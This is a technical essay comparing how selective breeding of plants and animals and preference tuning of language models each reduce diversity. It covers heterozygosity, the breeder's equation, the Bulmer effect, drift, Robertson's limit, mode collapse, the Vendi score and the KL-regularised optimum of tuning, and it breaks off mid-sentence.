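# Loss of diversity under preference selection: plant and animal breeding compared with tuned language models

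## Breeding, preference tuning and how diversity is measured in each

Selective breeding means changing a plant or animal population by choosing which members become parents. Preference tuning means training a language model, a program that generates text, to produce outputs that a preference signal scores highly. A preference signal here is any score or choice that decides which candidates are favoured, such as a breeding index, a show judge's decision, a human rating or the output of a model that predicts human ratings. The two practices have separate histories, but both repeatedly score candidates and favour the high scorers. Variety tends to shrink in both. Geneticists have had a mathematical theory of that loss for almost a century, while developers of language models began to measure it in their models only recently and with different methods.

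### One turn of the breeding cycle

A breeding programme starts with a goal, such as more milk per cow without a loss of fertility. Groen Kennisnet's *Key issues in basics of animal breeding* (2024), part of a Dutch online textbook, lists the next steps. Breeders record their animals' traits, pedigrees and often DNA, and use these records to estimate each animal's breeding value. They select parents based on those estimates and mate them, then check how much the population has changed and how much genetic diversity is left. The cycle repeats with the new generation, and Groen Kennisnet's *Introduction to animal breeding* adds that the results of the check may lead breeders to change the goal.

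Breeders use breeding value, the part of an animal's merit that its offspring inherit on average, because a good performer can be a poor parent. A cow may give a lot of milk because she had good feed, which does not pass to her calves. Today breeders estimate breeding value mostly from DNA markers. Plant breeders repeat the same cycle of crossing, field evaluation and selection of new parents. *Strengthening Public Breeding Pipelines by Emphasizing Quantitative Genetics Principles* sets out the breeder's equation for the gain per year, which the next section covers.

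Mating gives the offspring of selected animals new combinations of genes. An animal carries two copies of each gene, one from each parent. The copies may be different variants, or alleles. If they differ, the animal is heterozygous for that gene; if they match, it is homozygous. Each sperm or egg receives one copy from each pair by chance, which geneticists call Mendelian sampling, so two full siblings can differ widely. The next round of selection acts on these differences. According to Groen Kennisnet's *Genetic diversity and inbreeding*, selection brings no improvement in a population of genetically identical animals.

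### From base model to tuned model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Pretraining fits those probabilities to an enormous body of writing and produces the base model. Asking the base model for the same story sixteen times gives sixteen samples from a broad distribution, some good and some bad. Developers then tune the model in up to three stages.

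In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to make example answers more probable. The second stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Training widens the gap in probability between the two, relative to the gap in a frozen reference copy of the model. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward scores them, and each update makes higher-scoring answers more probable and lower-scoring ones less probable. The reward can come from a reward model, which developers train on human comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. The procedure is then called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward can also come from an automatic checker that runs a program or compares a sum with the known result.

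*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studies Olmo 3, an open family of models whose developers released a checkpoint after every training stage. Pretraining used about 6 trillion tokens. The reasoning version then trained on about 2.3 million worked solutions that two other models had written, about 200,000 preference pairs, and about 105,000 prompts whose answers could be checked automatically. Other developers skip or merge stages, and one version of Olmo 3 went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

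### Measuring variety in a breeding population

Expected heterozygosity is the probability that two alleles drawn at random from the population differ. *Comparison of Plasmodium falciparum allelic frequency distribution in different endemic settings*, a study of malaria parasites, gives the usual formula:

$$H_E = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(1 - \sum_i p_i^2\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the frequency of allele $i$ and $n$ is the sample size. The factor in front corrects for the chance of drawing the same copy twice. In a large sample, the value is 0.5 for two alleles at 50% each, 0.18 for two alleles at 90% and 10%, and zero when only one allele remains.

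*A note on the rationale for estimating genealogical coancestry from molecular markers* defines the coancestry of two individuals as the probability that an allele drawn from one and an allele drawn from the other, at the same place in the genome, are identical by descent, meaning that both are copies of one ancestral allele. An animal's inbreeding coefficient is the same probability for its own two alleles, and it equals the coancestry of its parents. A parent and its offspring have a coancestry of 0.25 if there is no earlier inbreeding, so a calf from a bull mated to his own daughter has an inbreeding coefficient of 0.25. Breeders monitor this coefficient because inbreeding is itself harmful. It exposes recessive defects, and Groen Kennisnet's *Monitoring populations* (2024) notes that a large meta-analysis across animal species found unfavourable effects on all sorts of traits.

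Both coefficients depend on how far back the pedigree goes. With DNA markers, a geneticist can simply check whether two alleles match, regardless of where they came from. *Genome-Wide Estimates of Coancestry and Inbreeding in a Closed Herd*, on Iberian pigs, uses a measure based on these matches, called molecular coancestry, alongside the pedigree version. Averaged over every pair in a herd, including each animal paired with itself, molecular coancestry equals $\sum p_i^2$. This is one minus the expected heterozygosity before the sample correction, so lower heterozygosity means higher average similarity.

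Effective population size describes how fast a population loses variation, not how much it has. Each generation is a finite sample of the last, so some alleles disappear by chance, which is called genetic drift. Sewall Wright showed in 1931 that an idealised population of $N$ breeding individuals loses heterozygosity at a rate of $1/(2N)$ per generation. The effective size of a real population is the $N$ that matches its actual rate of loss. At an effective size of 50, the loss is 1% per generation, and about 82% of the heterozygosity remains after twenty generations. *The Importance of Effective Population Size in Conservation and Biodiversity Monitoring* recounts that Wright also saw that unequal family sizes can push the effective number far below the number of parents. Ten bulls and a thousand cows have an effective size of about 40. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) therefore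 treats effective size as the key indicator for livestock breeds and considers a headcount insufficient.

### Measuring variety in a model's outputs

In preference tuning, policy entropy is the diversity measure that takes the least extra computation, because training already computes the necessary probabilities. It is $-\sum p \log p$ over the possible next tokens at each position, averaged over many positions. A value near zero means that the model gives almost all the probability to one token at most positions. Because the measure works on tokens rather than meanings, a model that only rewords one idea with synonyms can still have fairly high entropy.

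For differences in meaning, researchers use sentence embeddings. A separate model converts each output into a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar content point in similar directions. Karouzos and his co-authors drew 16 outputs per prompt and took the mean distance over all pairs:

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

where $K$ is the number of outputs and $\cos(e_i,e_j)$ is the similarity of two embeddings. This is heterozygosity with a graded scale. Replace the cosine with a cruder similarity, 1 if two outputs are identical and 0 if they are not, and the expression turns into $H_E$ exactly, sample correction included, with distinct answers in the place of alleles. Both numbers say how different two random draws are. Geneticists have a graded version too: nucleotide diversity, the mean number of mismatched letters between two DNA sequences. Nielsen,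 Pasarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology*, point out that it is proportional to mean pairwise dissimilarity when similarity falls in a straight line with each mismatch.

The shared formula has shared weaknesses. Two equally common and wholly unrelated answers give a mean distance of 0.5 in a large sample, four give 0.75 and eight give 0.875, so each doubling registers less than the one before. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that doubles each time. It starts from a table of similarities between all $n$ outputs, divided by $n$. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of that table, which play the part of frequencies for its independent directions of variation, add up to one. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

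$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

The Vendi score runs from 1, when all the outputs are identical, to $n$, the number of outputs, when none resembles any other. It can be read as the effective number of distinct outputs. Ninety copies of one answer and ten of an unrelated one score 1.38. The idea came from ecology, where the same formula, the exponential of entropy, gives an effective number of species. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family with a parameter, $q$, that sets how much rare types count. At $q=2$, if any two outputs are treated as either identical or completely different, the score is $1/\sum p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the share of outputs of type $i$. Geneticists call this the effective number of alleles. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) places the Vendi score in a group of measures, most of which can also be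 read as effective numbers.

The choice between these measures can change whether diversity appears to fall. Nielsen's group simulated a single clone spreading through a varied population, roughly what happens when selection strongly favours one type. Nucleotide diversity sometimes rose and sometimes fell as the clone took over, because a clone that differs a lot from the rest of the population increases the average distance at first. Only a Vendi score with $q$ set very low, which makes it most sensitive to rare types, fell consistently. A steady mean pairwise distance is therefore weak evidence that no type is taking over, in a herd or in a model. The Vendi score also depends on the user's choice of similarity function, and gibberish scores very well on it, which is why Friedman and Dieng want it used alongside a measure of quality.

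Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, reflects both diversity and quality. Suppose two models each get half of their answers right. The first solves half the problems every time and the other half never, so its pass@16 is 50%. The second has an even chance on every problem, so its pass@16 is almost 100%. In the Olmo 3 measurements on a set of programming tasks, the reasoning version scored higher than the plain instruction-following version with one attempt per task (87.7% to 81.2%) but lower with sixteen (95.7% to 98.2%). Breeders have a related measure. *Improving selection decisions with mating information by accounting for Mendelian sampling variances* argues for picking parents that can produce some outstanding offspring, which is different from producing a high average.

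### Mode collapse and model collapse

Mode collapse is the concentration of a tuned model's outputs on a few typical answers when many good ones exist. The term comes from generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator that often learned to make only some of the kinds of picture in its training data. A 2022 post on an online forum for AI alignment research applied it to language models. The post described text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions, which gave nearly the same reply every time it was asked "are bugs real?" and very often chose 97 when asked for a random number up to 100. An untuned OpenAI model's answers varied much more. The post first attributed the difference to RLHF, but a later correction said that text-davinci-002 had not gone through RLHF. According to OpenAI, it had been trained on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs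 that raters had scored 7 out of 7.

Training a model only on outputs above a cutoff is what breeders call truncation selection, their simplest scheme, and evidently it can reduce diversity without reinforcement learning. *Generative AI mode collapse* lists everyday signs of this loss, such as models that push every poem towards rhyme. It also notes that raising the sampling temperature, which normally makes a model's choices more varied, does little to restore variety.

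Model collapse also reduces diversity, but it doesn't require a preference signal. Vanmassenhove (2025), in *Losing our Tail, Again*, uses the term for the process in which generated text repeatedly re-enters the training data and the distribution drifts, losing its rare parts first. In one translation experiment she describes, the French feminine plural *présidentes* disappeared entirely. Other researchers use the term for a wider range of failures. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) compares model collapse to the Wright–Fisher model, the standard account of genetic drift, in which each generation is a random sample of the last and one allele eventually displaces all others without having any advantage.

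*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) works out the effective population size for this case. Take a body of text with $M$ positions, of which models rewrite a fraction $\alpha$ each round by sampling from the current text. Then

$$N_e = \frac{M}{2\alpha(2-\alpha)}$$

A thousand positions have an effective size of 500 if models replace all of them each round, and about 2,600 if they replace a tenth. Under drift alone, a word that fills $k$ of the $M$ positions has a probability of $k/M$ of eventually filling them all, and its frequency does not change on average. The clearest difference between the two collapses is that drift has no direction and slows as the sample grows, whereas a preference signal pushes the same way every time, and a larger sample does not stop it. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) extends the drift model to whole populations of AI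 models. Breeding always involves both drift and selection, because the selected parents are few. Repeatedly filtering a model's outputs and retraining on what is left also involves both.

### What corresponds to what

The following chapters compare a model's distribution of outputs to a population of plants or animals, a training round to a generation, and the reward to the breeding goal.

| Breeding | Preference tuning |
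|---|---|
| Population | Distribution of a model's outputs |
| Individual | One output |
| Generation | One training round |
| Breeding goal | Reward |
| Estimated breeding value | Score that one output receives |
| Expected heterozygosity, nucleotide diversity | Mean pairwise embedding distance |
| Effective number of alleles | Vendi score |
| Molecular coancestry of two animals | Similarity of two outputs |
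| Inbreeding coefficient | None: an output has no paired gene copies |
| Effective population size | Defined for text that models rewrite; no standard measure for a single tuning run |
| Mating and Mendelian sampling | None within ordinary tuning |

The most important difference between breeding and preference tuning is that model outputs do not mate, so two good answers never combine to produce a third. Instead, each update changes the weights, the numbers that the model computes with, and every later output is sampled from those weights. An update that rewards one answer can therefore change replies to prompts that nobody scored, whereas a bull passes his genes only to his descendants. Outputs also have no pedigree, so their similarity corresponds to molecular coancestry, not coancestry by descent.

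Breeding and tuning also differ in how permanent the loss of diversity is. An allele whose frequency falls to zero is gone from the herd unless a mutation or an outside animal brings it back. A language model's standard output step gives every token some probability above zero, so an answer that tuning has made extremely rare is still possible. Model weights are also files, so a developer can copy a base model exactly before tuning and return to it years later if the copy is kept.

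## Breeding theory on how selection uses up variance

In breeding theory, the gain from one round of selection depends on the same variance that selection then reduces. This is the additive genetic variance, $V_A$, which is the variance of breeding values in a population. Breeders observe the phenotypic variance, $V_P$, which also reflects feed, health and luck. The heritability, $h^2$, is the ratio $V_A/V_P$.

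### The breeder's equation

The selection differential, $S$, is the amount by which the selected parents' mean exceeds the mean of the whole population. Only part of this lead reaches the offspring. *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a textbook chapter, derives that part by regression. If an animal measures $z$ in a population with mean $\mu$, the best estimate of its breeding value from that one number is $h^2(z-\mu)$. The slope is $h^2$ because the covariance between measurement and breeding value is $V_A$, and regression divides it by $V_P$. Averaging over the selected parents gives $h^2S$. Offspring on average match the mean breeding value of their parents, so the response $R$, the change in the population mean from one generation to the next, is

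$$R = h^2 S$$

This is the breeder's equation, which Jay Lush popularised in 1937.

$S$ depends on how strict the breeder is and also on how much the population varies. Dividing it by the phenotypic standard deviation, $\sigma_P$, leaves only the strictness, which is the selection intensity, $i$. For a normally distributed trait, $i$ is 0.80 if the best half of the population breeds, 1.40 if the top 20% does and 2.06 if the top 5% does. Putting $S = i\sigma_P$ into the equation gives

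$$R = i\,h^2\sigma_P = \frac{i\,V_A}{\sigma_P}$$

For a given selection intensity and phenotypic spread, the response to selection is proportional to the additive genetic variance, $V_A$, so even the strictest selection produces no response when $V_A$ is zero.

The rest of this section uses the example of a trait with $V_A = 50$ and $V_P = 100$, so $\sigma_P$ is 10 and the heritability is 0.5. The breeder keeps the top 20%. These parents average 14 units above the population mean, and their offspring average 7 units above it. If the breeder could choose only the mothers, as when a plant breeder picks plants after pollination, the gain would be 3.5 units.

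The equation also has a form that needs no cut-off, in which the expected change in mean breeding value equals the covariance between breeding value and relative fitness (an animal's number of offspring divided by the population average). This form applies whenever better animals leave more offspring, however the breeder arranges that. The simple form $R = h^2S$ also requires offspring values to rise linearly with parental values. A single gene of large effect can make this relationship nonlinear, and then two groups of parents with the same mean can have offspring with different means.

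### Traits that nobody selected

Many genes affect more than one trait, so selection on one trait moves others. If the breeder selects on trait $x$, trait $y$ changes by the response in $x$ multiplied by the regression of $y$'s breeding value on $x$'s. Orive (2018) writes out this correlated response, which can also be put in terms of selection intensity:

$$CR_y = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_A(x,y)}{V_{A(x)}}\,R_x = i\,h_x\,r_A\,\sigma_{A(y)}$$

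Here $\mathrm{Cov}_A(x,y)$ is the covariance of the two breeding values, $r_A$ is their correlation, which lies between −1 and 1, and $\sigma_{A(y)}$ is the standard deviation of breeding values for $y$. If $y$ is some aspect of fertility with $\sigma_{A(y)} = 5$ and $r_A$ is −0.3, selecting the top 20% on the example trait lowers fertility by about 1.5 units in the first generation, even though the breeder did not consider fertility when selecting.

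According to *Lecture 6*, from a course on selection, the correlated change in $y$ can be positive, negative or zero, even when the selected parents are above average in $y$. The change depends on the parents' breeding values for $y$, which their measured values can misrepresent, so multiplying their measured lead by $y$'s heritability is not a reliable way to predict it.

### The Bulmer effect

The breeder's equation predicts the response to selection well in the first generation. By the second, the additive genetic variance, $V_A$, is already lower. Most of this early decline is the Bulmer effect, which Michael Bulmer described in 1971. It largely reverses when selection stops.

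Keeping only the top scorers leaves a group of parents with similar scores. If scores are normally distributed, the variance of the parents' scores is $(1-k)V_P$, where

$$k = i(i - t)$$

and $t$ is the truncation point, the cut-off in standard deviations above the mean. For the top 20%, $t$ is 0.84 and $k$ is 0.78. Breeding values narrow less than scores do, because the score is only a partial guide to them. Their variance among the parents is $(1 - kh^2)V_A$, which is about 30.5 in the example.

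An offspring's breeding value is half its father's plus half its mother's, plus a random deviation from Mendelian sampling, the chance draw of one gene copy from each pair. Halving a quantity quarters its variance, so two parents together contribute half the variance that exists among parents. Mendelian sampling contributes $\tfrac{1}{2}V_{A0}$, where $V_{A0}$ is the variance before selection began, and selection among the parents does not reduce this part. The next generation therefore has

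$$V_{A(\text{next})} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - kh^2)V_A + \tfrac{1}{2}V_{A0}$$

In the example, the parents contribute 15.2 and Mendelian sampling 25, so $V_A$ falls from 50 to about 40. The heritability also falls, to 0.45, so the next round of selection removes less variance. $V_A$ then falls to 38.1 and 37.6 and settles near 37.5, where Mendelian sampling restores as much variance each generation as selection removes. The response per generation falls from 7.0 units to 5.9, then 5.7, and settles at about 5.6, so the breeder loses a fifth of the rate of gain within a few generations.

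Selection reduces variance by creating an association between genes. When two genes add to the same trait, an animal with a poor allele of one passes the cut-off only if it has a good allele of the other. Among the selected parents, good alleles of one gene therefore tend to occur with poor alleles of the other. Their effects partly cancel within each animal, so the animals are more alike than their allele frequencies would suggest. Geneticists call this association linkage disequilibrium, although the genes need not be on the same chromosome.

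Since the alleles are still there, the loss is reversible. Mating and recombination halve the association each generation if the genes separate freely. If the breeder in the example started choosing parents at random, $V_A$ would rise from 37.5 to 43.7, 46.9 and 48.4 over three generations. Dekkers gives an example of stricter selection in *Impact of Selection on Genetic Variance*, where only the top 5% breed and $V_A$ starts at 100. It drops to 78 after one generation and 73 after four. Five generations after selection stops, it is back at 99.

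Genes close together on a chromosome separate less often, so their associations last longer. *Linkage disequilibrium and genetic variability* (Bulmer, 1974) showed that the size of the effect depends on the harmonic mean of the recombination fractions, a kind of average of how often pairs of genes separate. This mean is close to 0.5 in species with many chromosomes, but Bulmer put it at 0.1 or less in the fruit fly, which has few. At 0.1, Bulmer's formula gives a $V_A$ of about 23 in the running example, instead of 37.5. Simulations in *Interactions of selection, linkage and drift in the dynamics of polygenic characters* (Hospital and Chevalet, 1996) show that this stored variance can be released much later. Low recombination keeps good and poor alleles together early in a programme, and a lucky recombination can raise $V_A$ again while selection is still going on.

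The effect can be very large within a single breeding cycle. Lara, Pocrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal and genomic analysis of additive genetic variance in breeding programmes*, simulated a wheat programme with 2,100 genes for yield. Each cycle narrowed 10,000 new lines to 500, then 50, then 10. Between the first field stage and the final trial, genetic variance fell by 59%. Changes in allele frequency accounted for only 22% of that fall. Associations between genes, mostly on different chromosomes, accounted for the other 78%. These figures describe one simulated cycle that ended with ten lines, so chance affects them. Still, a breeder who measured only the total variance in the last trial would badly overestimate the permanent loss. Lara and her colleagues separate the permanent loss from the rest by also computing the genic variance, which is the variance that the allele frequencies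 alone would give.

The size of the Bulmer effect also depends on what the breeder selects on. *Response to genomic selection* (2012) compares selection on an animal's own measurements with selection on breeding values estimated from DNA markers, with the top 5% breeding in both cases. The effect reduces the response to selection on own measurements by 7% at a heritability of 0.1 and by 21% at 0.5. It reduces the response to marker-based selection by 27%, regardless of how accurate the estimates are. The markers capture only part of the genetic variance, but the breeder ranks animals on that part without error and so depletes it heavily. An animal's own measurement reflects all of its genes, plus noise, so selection on it spreads the depletion across all the genetic variance. If both methods start with an accuracy of 0.5, selection on own measurements ends up with 18% more response per generation.

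### Drift under selection

Drift removes variance permanently. Additive variance shrinks at the same rate as heterozygosity, by a fraction $1/(2N_e)$ per generation, where $N_e$ is the effective population size. When the numbers of males and females differ, the standard formula is

$$N_e = \frac{4N_mN_f}{N_m + N_f}$$

Ten sires and 1,000 dams give an $N_e$ of 39.6, which the previous section rounded to 40. Every calf gets half its genes from a bull, so half of each generation's gene copies pass through only ten animals. Doubling the dams to 2,000 raises $N_e$ only to 39.8, while doubling the sires to 20 raises it to 78.

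At an effective size of 40, the example trait loses about 1.25% of its additive variance to drift in the first generation, or 0.6 units, compared with almost 10 units from the Bulmer effect. But the loss from drift is permanent and repeats every generation, so half of the original variance is gone after 55 generations. Drift also lowers the level to which variance recovers when selection stops, because inbred parents have fewer differing pairs of alleles to reshuffle. If the parents' average inbreeding coefficient is $F$, Mendelian sampling variance falls to $1-F$ times its original size.

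Counting parents in this way assumes that every parent has the same expected number of offspring among the next generation's parents. Selection breaks that assumption. In *Inbreeding in artificial selection programmes* (1961), Robertson pointed out that families that are better at the trait under selection supply more of the next parents, which makes the effective size smaller than the number of parents. According to *Impact of selection on effective population size*, a later commentary on Robertson's paper, simulations showed that his formulas exaggerated the effect, and nobody knew why until Wray and Thompson explained it in 1990. Selection raises the mean of the population that the next generation competes in, so the descendants of a selected animal inherit less of its advantage than Robertson had assumed.

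### Fixation and the infinitesimal model

Selection also changes allele frequencies. A gene with two alleles at frequencies $p$ and $1-p$ contributes variance in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 50% and zero at fixation, when every copy in the population is the same allele. As selection makes a rare favourable allele more common, the variance from that gene therefore rises until the allele reaches 50% and then falls. *The “New Synthesis”* (Barton, 2022) shows this pattern in a simulation where the most favourable value of a trait suddenly moves a long way. The variance rises sharply and then slowly declines.

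How fast selection changes allele frequencies depends on how many genes affect the trait. LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection* gives an example in which the average individual carries 100 alleles that increase a trait and the average selected parent carries 108, which raises the frequency of these alleles from 50% to 54%. The product $p(1-p)$ then falls from 0.25 to 0.2484, a loss of less than 1%, although the mean has shifted noticeably.

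The infinitesimal model assumes that many genes add to a trait, and that their number goes to infinity while the effect of each shrinks to zero. *Singular effect of linkage on long-term genetic gain in Fisher’s infinitesimal model* traces the model to R. A. Fisher's work from 1918 onwards. Under the model, the trait mean can move as far as the breeder's equation predicts without any single allele frequency changing noticeably, so selection itself causes no permanent loss of variance. The variance still falls through the Bulmer effect and drift, and a breeder can predict both from the selection intensity, the accuracy of selection and the rate of inbreeding.

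If a trait depends on $n$ genes of equal effect, all starting at a frequency of 50%, frequency changes in the first generation permanently remove a fraction $i^2h^2/(2n)$ of the variance. With ten times as many genes, the loss is a tenth as large for the same gain of 7 units. *The infinitesimal model with dominance* tests the model with a simulation that kept the better of every two possible offspring. Total genetic variance dropped immediately because of negative associations between genes, but the components that depend on allele frequencies hardly differed from those in a simulation without selection.

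No trait has infinitely many genes, and Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, calls the infinitesimal model practical but biologically unrealistic. But there is good evidence that traits can depend on very many genes. By 2010, geneticists had found almost 50 places in the genome that affect human height, probably including some of the most important, and together these explained only about 5% of the genetic variation in height. Barton names pesticide resistance and pigmentation as traits where a few genes often account for most of the variation. The model is a poor guide for such traits because selection can fix the main alleles within a few generations.

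### Robertson's limit

If drift is the only permanent loss, there is a ceiling on what selection can ever achieve with the variation a population starts with. Alan Robertson worked it out in a paper of 1960. ICTS, a research institute in India, has lecture notes that derive it by adding up the responses. Each generation's variance is $1 - 1/(2N_e)$ times the last, and so is its response if $\sigma_P$ stays about the same. With $R_1$ as the response in the first generation,

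$$R_{\text{total}} = R_1\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\left(1 - \frac{1}{2N_e}\right)^t = 2N_eR_1$$

The total response to selection reaches half its final value after about $1.4N_e$ generations. In the running example, with an effective size of 40 and leaving out the Bulmer effect, the limit is 80 ($2N_e$) times the first generation's gain of 7 units, or 560 units. The population gets halfway there in about 56 generations, which is about 112 years at two years per generation.

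*The limits to artificial selection for body weight in the mouse* (Roberts, 1966) sets out the conditions on which Robertson's result depends. The genes must act additively, and selection on each must be weak enough that few favourable alleles reach fixation quickly. With dominance, where one allele masks another, the total response can be well above $2N_eR_1$, and for rare recessive alleles the halfway point can come as late as $2N_e$ generations. Response can also stop while plenty of variance remains if selection favours animals with two different alleles of a gene, or if natural selection opposes the breeder's selection, for example because the most extreme animals are less fertile.

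With a finite number of genes, the supply of useful alleles can run out long before the limit. Hill and Rasbash (1986), in *Models of long term artificial selection in finite population*, use a standard formula for the probability that a favourable allele at starting frequency $q$ eventually reaches fixation:

$$u = \frac{1 - e^{-2N_esq}}{1 - e^{-2N_es}}, \qquad s = \frac{i\,a}{\sigma_P}$$

Here $a$ is the difference in the trait between animals with two good copies of the gene and animals with two poor ones, and $s$ is the advantage that selection gives to the good pair. Applied to the running example, with an effective size of 40, equal genes that all start at 50% and no Bulmer effect, the formula gives:

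| Number of genes | Frequency of good alleles after one generation | Variance lost through this change | Chance that a good allele eventually disappears | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.5% | 0.5% | Almost 0 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 51.1% | 0.05% | 3% | 298 |
| 10,000 | 50.35% | 0.005% | 25% | 508 |
| Infinitely many | 50% | 0 | 50% | 560 |

All four populations gain the same 7 units in the first generation, so the breeder could not tell them apart from that gain. With 100 genes, selection fixes nearly every good allele and the total gain stops at 100 units, less than a fifth of Robertson's limit. With 10,000 genes, the total gain comes within 10% of the limit, but drift eliminates a quarter of the good alleles because selection on each gene is too weak to preserve them.

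Robertson suggested that if a population reaches half of its total response to selection in much less than $1.4N_e$ generations, most of the favourable alleles have probably reached fixation.

Geneticists disagree about which case is typical. For an ordinary trait with 200 genes of unequal effect and an effective size of 50, Hill and Rasbash expected selection to fix all the useful variation and move the mean by about eight phenotypic standard deviations, whereas Robertson's formula would give 60. Barton holds that Robertson's limit fits observations remarkably well, which would mean that most traits depend on so many genes that drift affects each one more than selection does. The question is hard to settle from response curves because, according to Hill, models with realistic mixtures of large and small effects fitted the gain after 50 generations in a collection of experiments well, but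 an infinitesimal model with mutation fitted almost as well. The number of genes hardly matters over a few generations but may matter a great deal over a hundred.

### Why stronger selection can end lower

Robertson's limit is proportional to $N_e \times i$. A breeder who measures a fixed number of animals can raise the selection intensity $i$ by keeping fewer of them as parents, but this lowers $N_e$ and speeds up drift. Suppose the breeder measures 200 animals a generation and the effective size equals the number of parents. The trait is the one in the running example, under the infinitesimal model and again without the Bulmer effect.

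| Share that breeds | Parents | Gain in the first generation | Limit | Generations to half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 10.3 | 206 | 14 |
| 20% | 40 | 7.0 | 560 | 56 |
| 50% | 100 | 4.0 | 800 | 140 |

Keeping 5% of the animals is best at first and stays ahead of keeping 20% for about 24 generations. Keeping half overtakes keeping 20% only after about 210 generations. Hill (1982), in *Predictions of response to artificial selection from new mutations*, notes that keeping 50% gives the highest limit for any fixed number of measured animals. A breeder who has to sell animals next year is unlikely to keep half, and given the long wait, that doesn't seem simply short-sighted. The case against keeping 5% is much stronger, because a poultry or pig breeder can reach the generation at which it falls behind. Breeders later developed formal ways to balance short-term and long-term gain,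 such as optimum contribution selection.

Adding parents raises the total gain from selection less if selection will fix all the useful alleles anyway. Hill and Rasbash found that when useful alleles start at a frequency of 50%, increasing the population beyond a moderate size adds little to the total gain. If most useful alleles start out rare, however, each doubling of even a very large population adds roughly another 10%, because rare alleles are easily lost in the first few generations and a larger population is more likely to keep them.

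### New mutation

Robertson's limit applies only to the variation that is present at the start. Mutation adds a little every generation, and geneticists write the amount of additive variance that it adds as $V_M$. Hill calculated what selection can do with it. New mutations raise the response in the following generation by only $iV_M/\sigma_P$. If selection then carries them forward for long enough, the mutations of one generation eventually yield about $2N_e$ times that amount. With a fresh set arriving each generation, the population settles into a steady rate of response:

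$$R_{\text{mutation}} = \frac{2N_e\,i\,V_M}{\sigma_P}$$

The same result follows from a balance between mutation and drift. Drift removes $V_A/(2N_e)$ per generation and mutation adds $V_M$, so the variance stops falling at $V_A = 2N_eV_M$.

In the fruit fly data that Hill collected, $V_M$ was about a thousandth of the environmental variance, which would be 0.05 units per generation in the running example. New mutations then add 0.007 units to the first response of 7.0, too little to detect. In the long run, with an effective size of 40, they keep $V_A$ at about 4 and response at about 0.76 units per generation, which is a ninth of the original rate but has no fixed end. According to the Evolution textbook, mutation alone can sustain a high heritability when the effective size is 1,000 or more.

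New mutations take a long time to affect the response to selection because each new allele starts as a single copy. Hill found that they had little effect for the first 20 or so generations. He concluded in 1982 that cattle and sheep breeders had probably used only existing variation, but that mutation might already be contributing in poultry, which had been selected for more than 30 generations. Mutation may also help explain why the Illinois maize experiment kept responding for so long. Barton attributes most of the response in selection experiments to the original variation, which recombination keeps turning into new combinations. His view is compatible with Hill's because mutation contributes more over time and in larger populations.

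Hill acknowledged that almost all measurements of $V_M$ came from bristle counts in fruit flies, and that his formula assumes new mutations raise the trait as often as they lower it and do no other harm. But many mutations reduce fertility or survival, and selection cannot make good use of them. Hill gave these harmful mutations as one explanation for experiments in which response stopped altogether, along with natural selection against extreme animals and gains too small to detect. Some traits also have a physical limit, such as one egg a day in hens.

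## Theory of how preference tuning narrows a language model's outputs

Preference tuning follows an equation much like the breeder's equation. As developers let a model move further from its starting point to gain reward, its average reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward among its outputs. Moving further usually reduces that variance eventually. Because outputs do not mate, the mathematics is simpler than in breeding, but ordinary tuning also has nothing like Mendelian sampling to restore variance.

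### The distribution that tuning aims at

Take one prompt and all its possible outputs $y$. Before tuning, a reference model (usually the model as it stands after supervised fine-tuning) produces each output with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. The reward gives each output a score $r(y)$. Developers rarely maximise the reward alone, because a model can then end up producing text that scores well and reads badly. They subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the tuned model's distribution $\pi$ moves away from the reference:

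$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The best distribution can be written down exactly. Define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

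Solving this for $r$ and putting the result into $J$ gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula using calculus.

Tuning multiplies the probability of every output by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This factor corresponds to fitness in breeding. With a very large $\beta$, the optimum is the reference model. As $\beta$ approaches zero, only the outputs with the highest reward keep any noticeable probability.

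### Reward variance sets the rate of gain

Lowering $\beta$ strengthens selection, so $1/\beta$ is a natural measure of how much selection the model has undergone. The derivative of $\log Z$ with respect to $1/\beta$ is the expected reward under $\pi^*$. Differentiating once more gives

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Var}(r)$$

This is the counterpart of the breeder's equation, with reward variance in place of $V_A$. It has no heritability term because the reward model gives an output the same score every time the tuned model produces it. If all outputs score the same, more selection has no effect.

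The correlated response has a counterpart too. For any other property $g$ of an output, such as its length,

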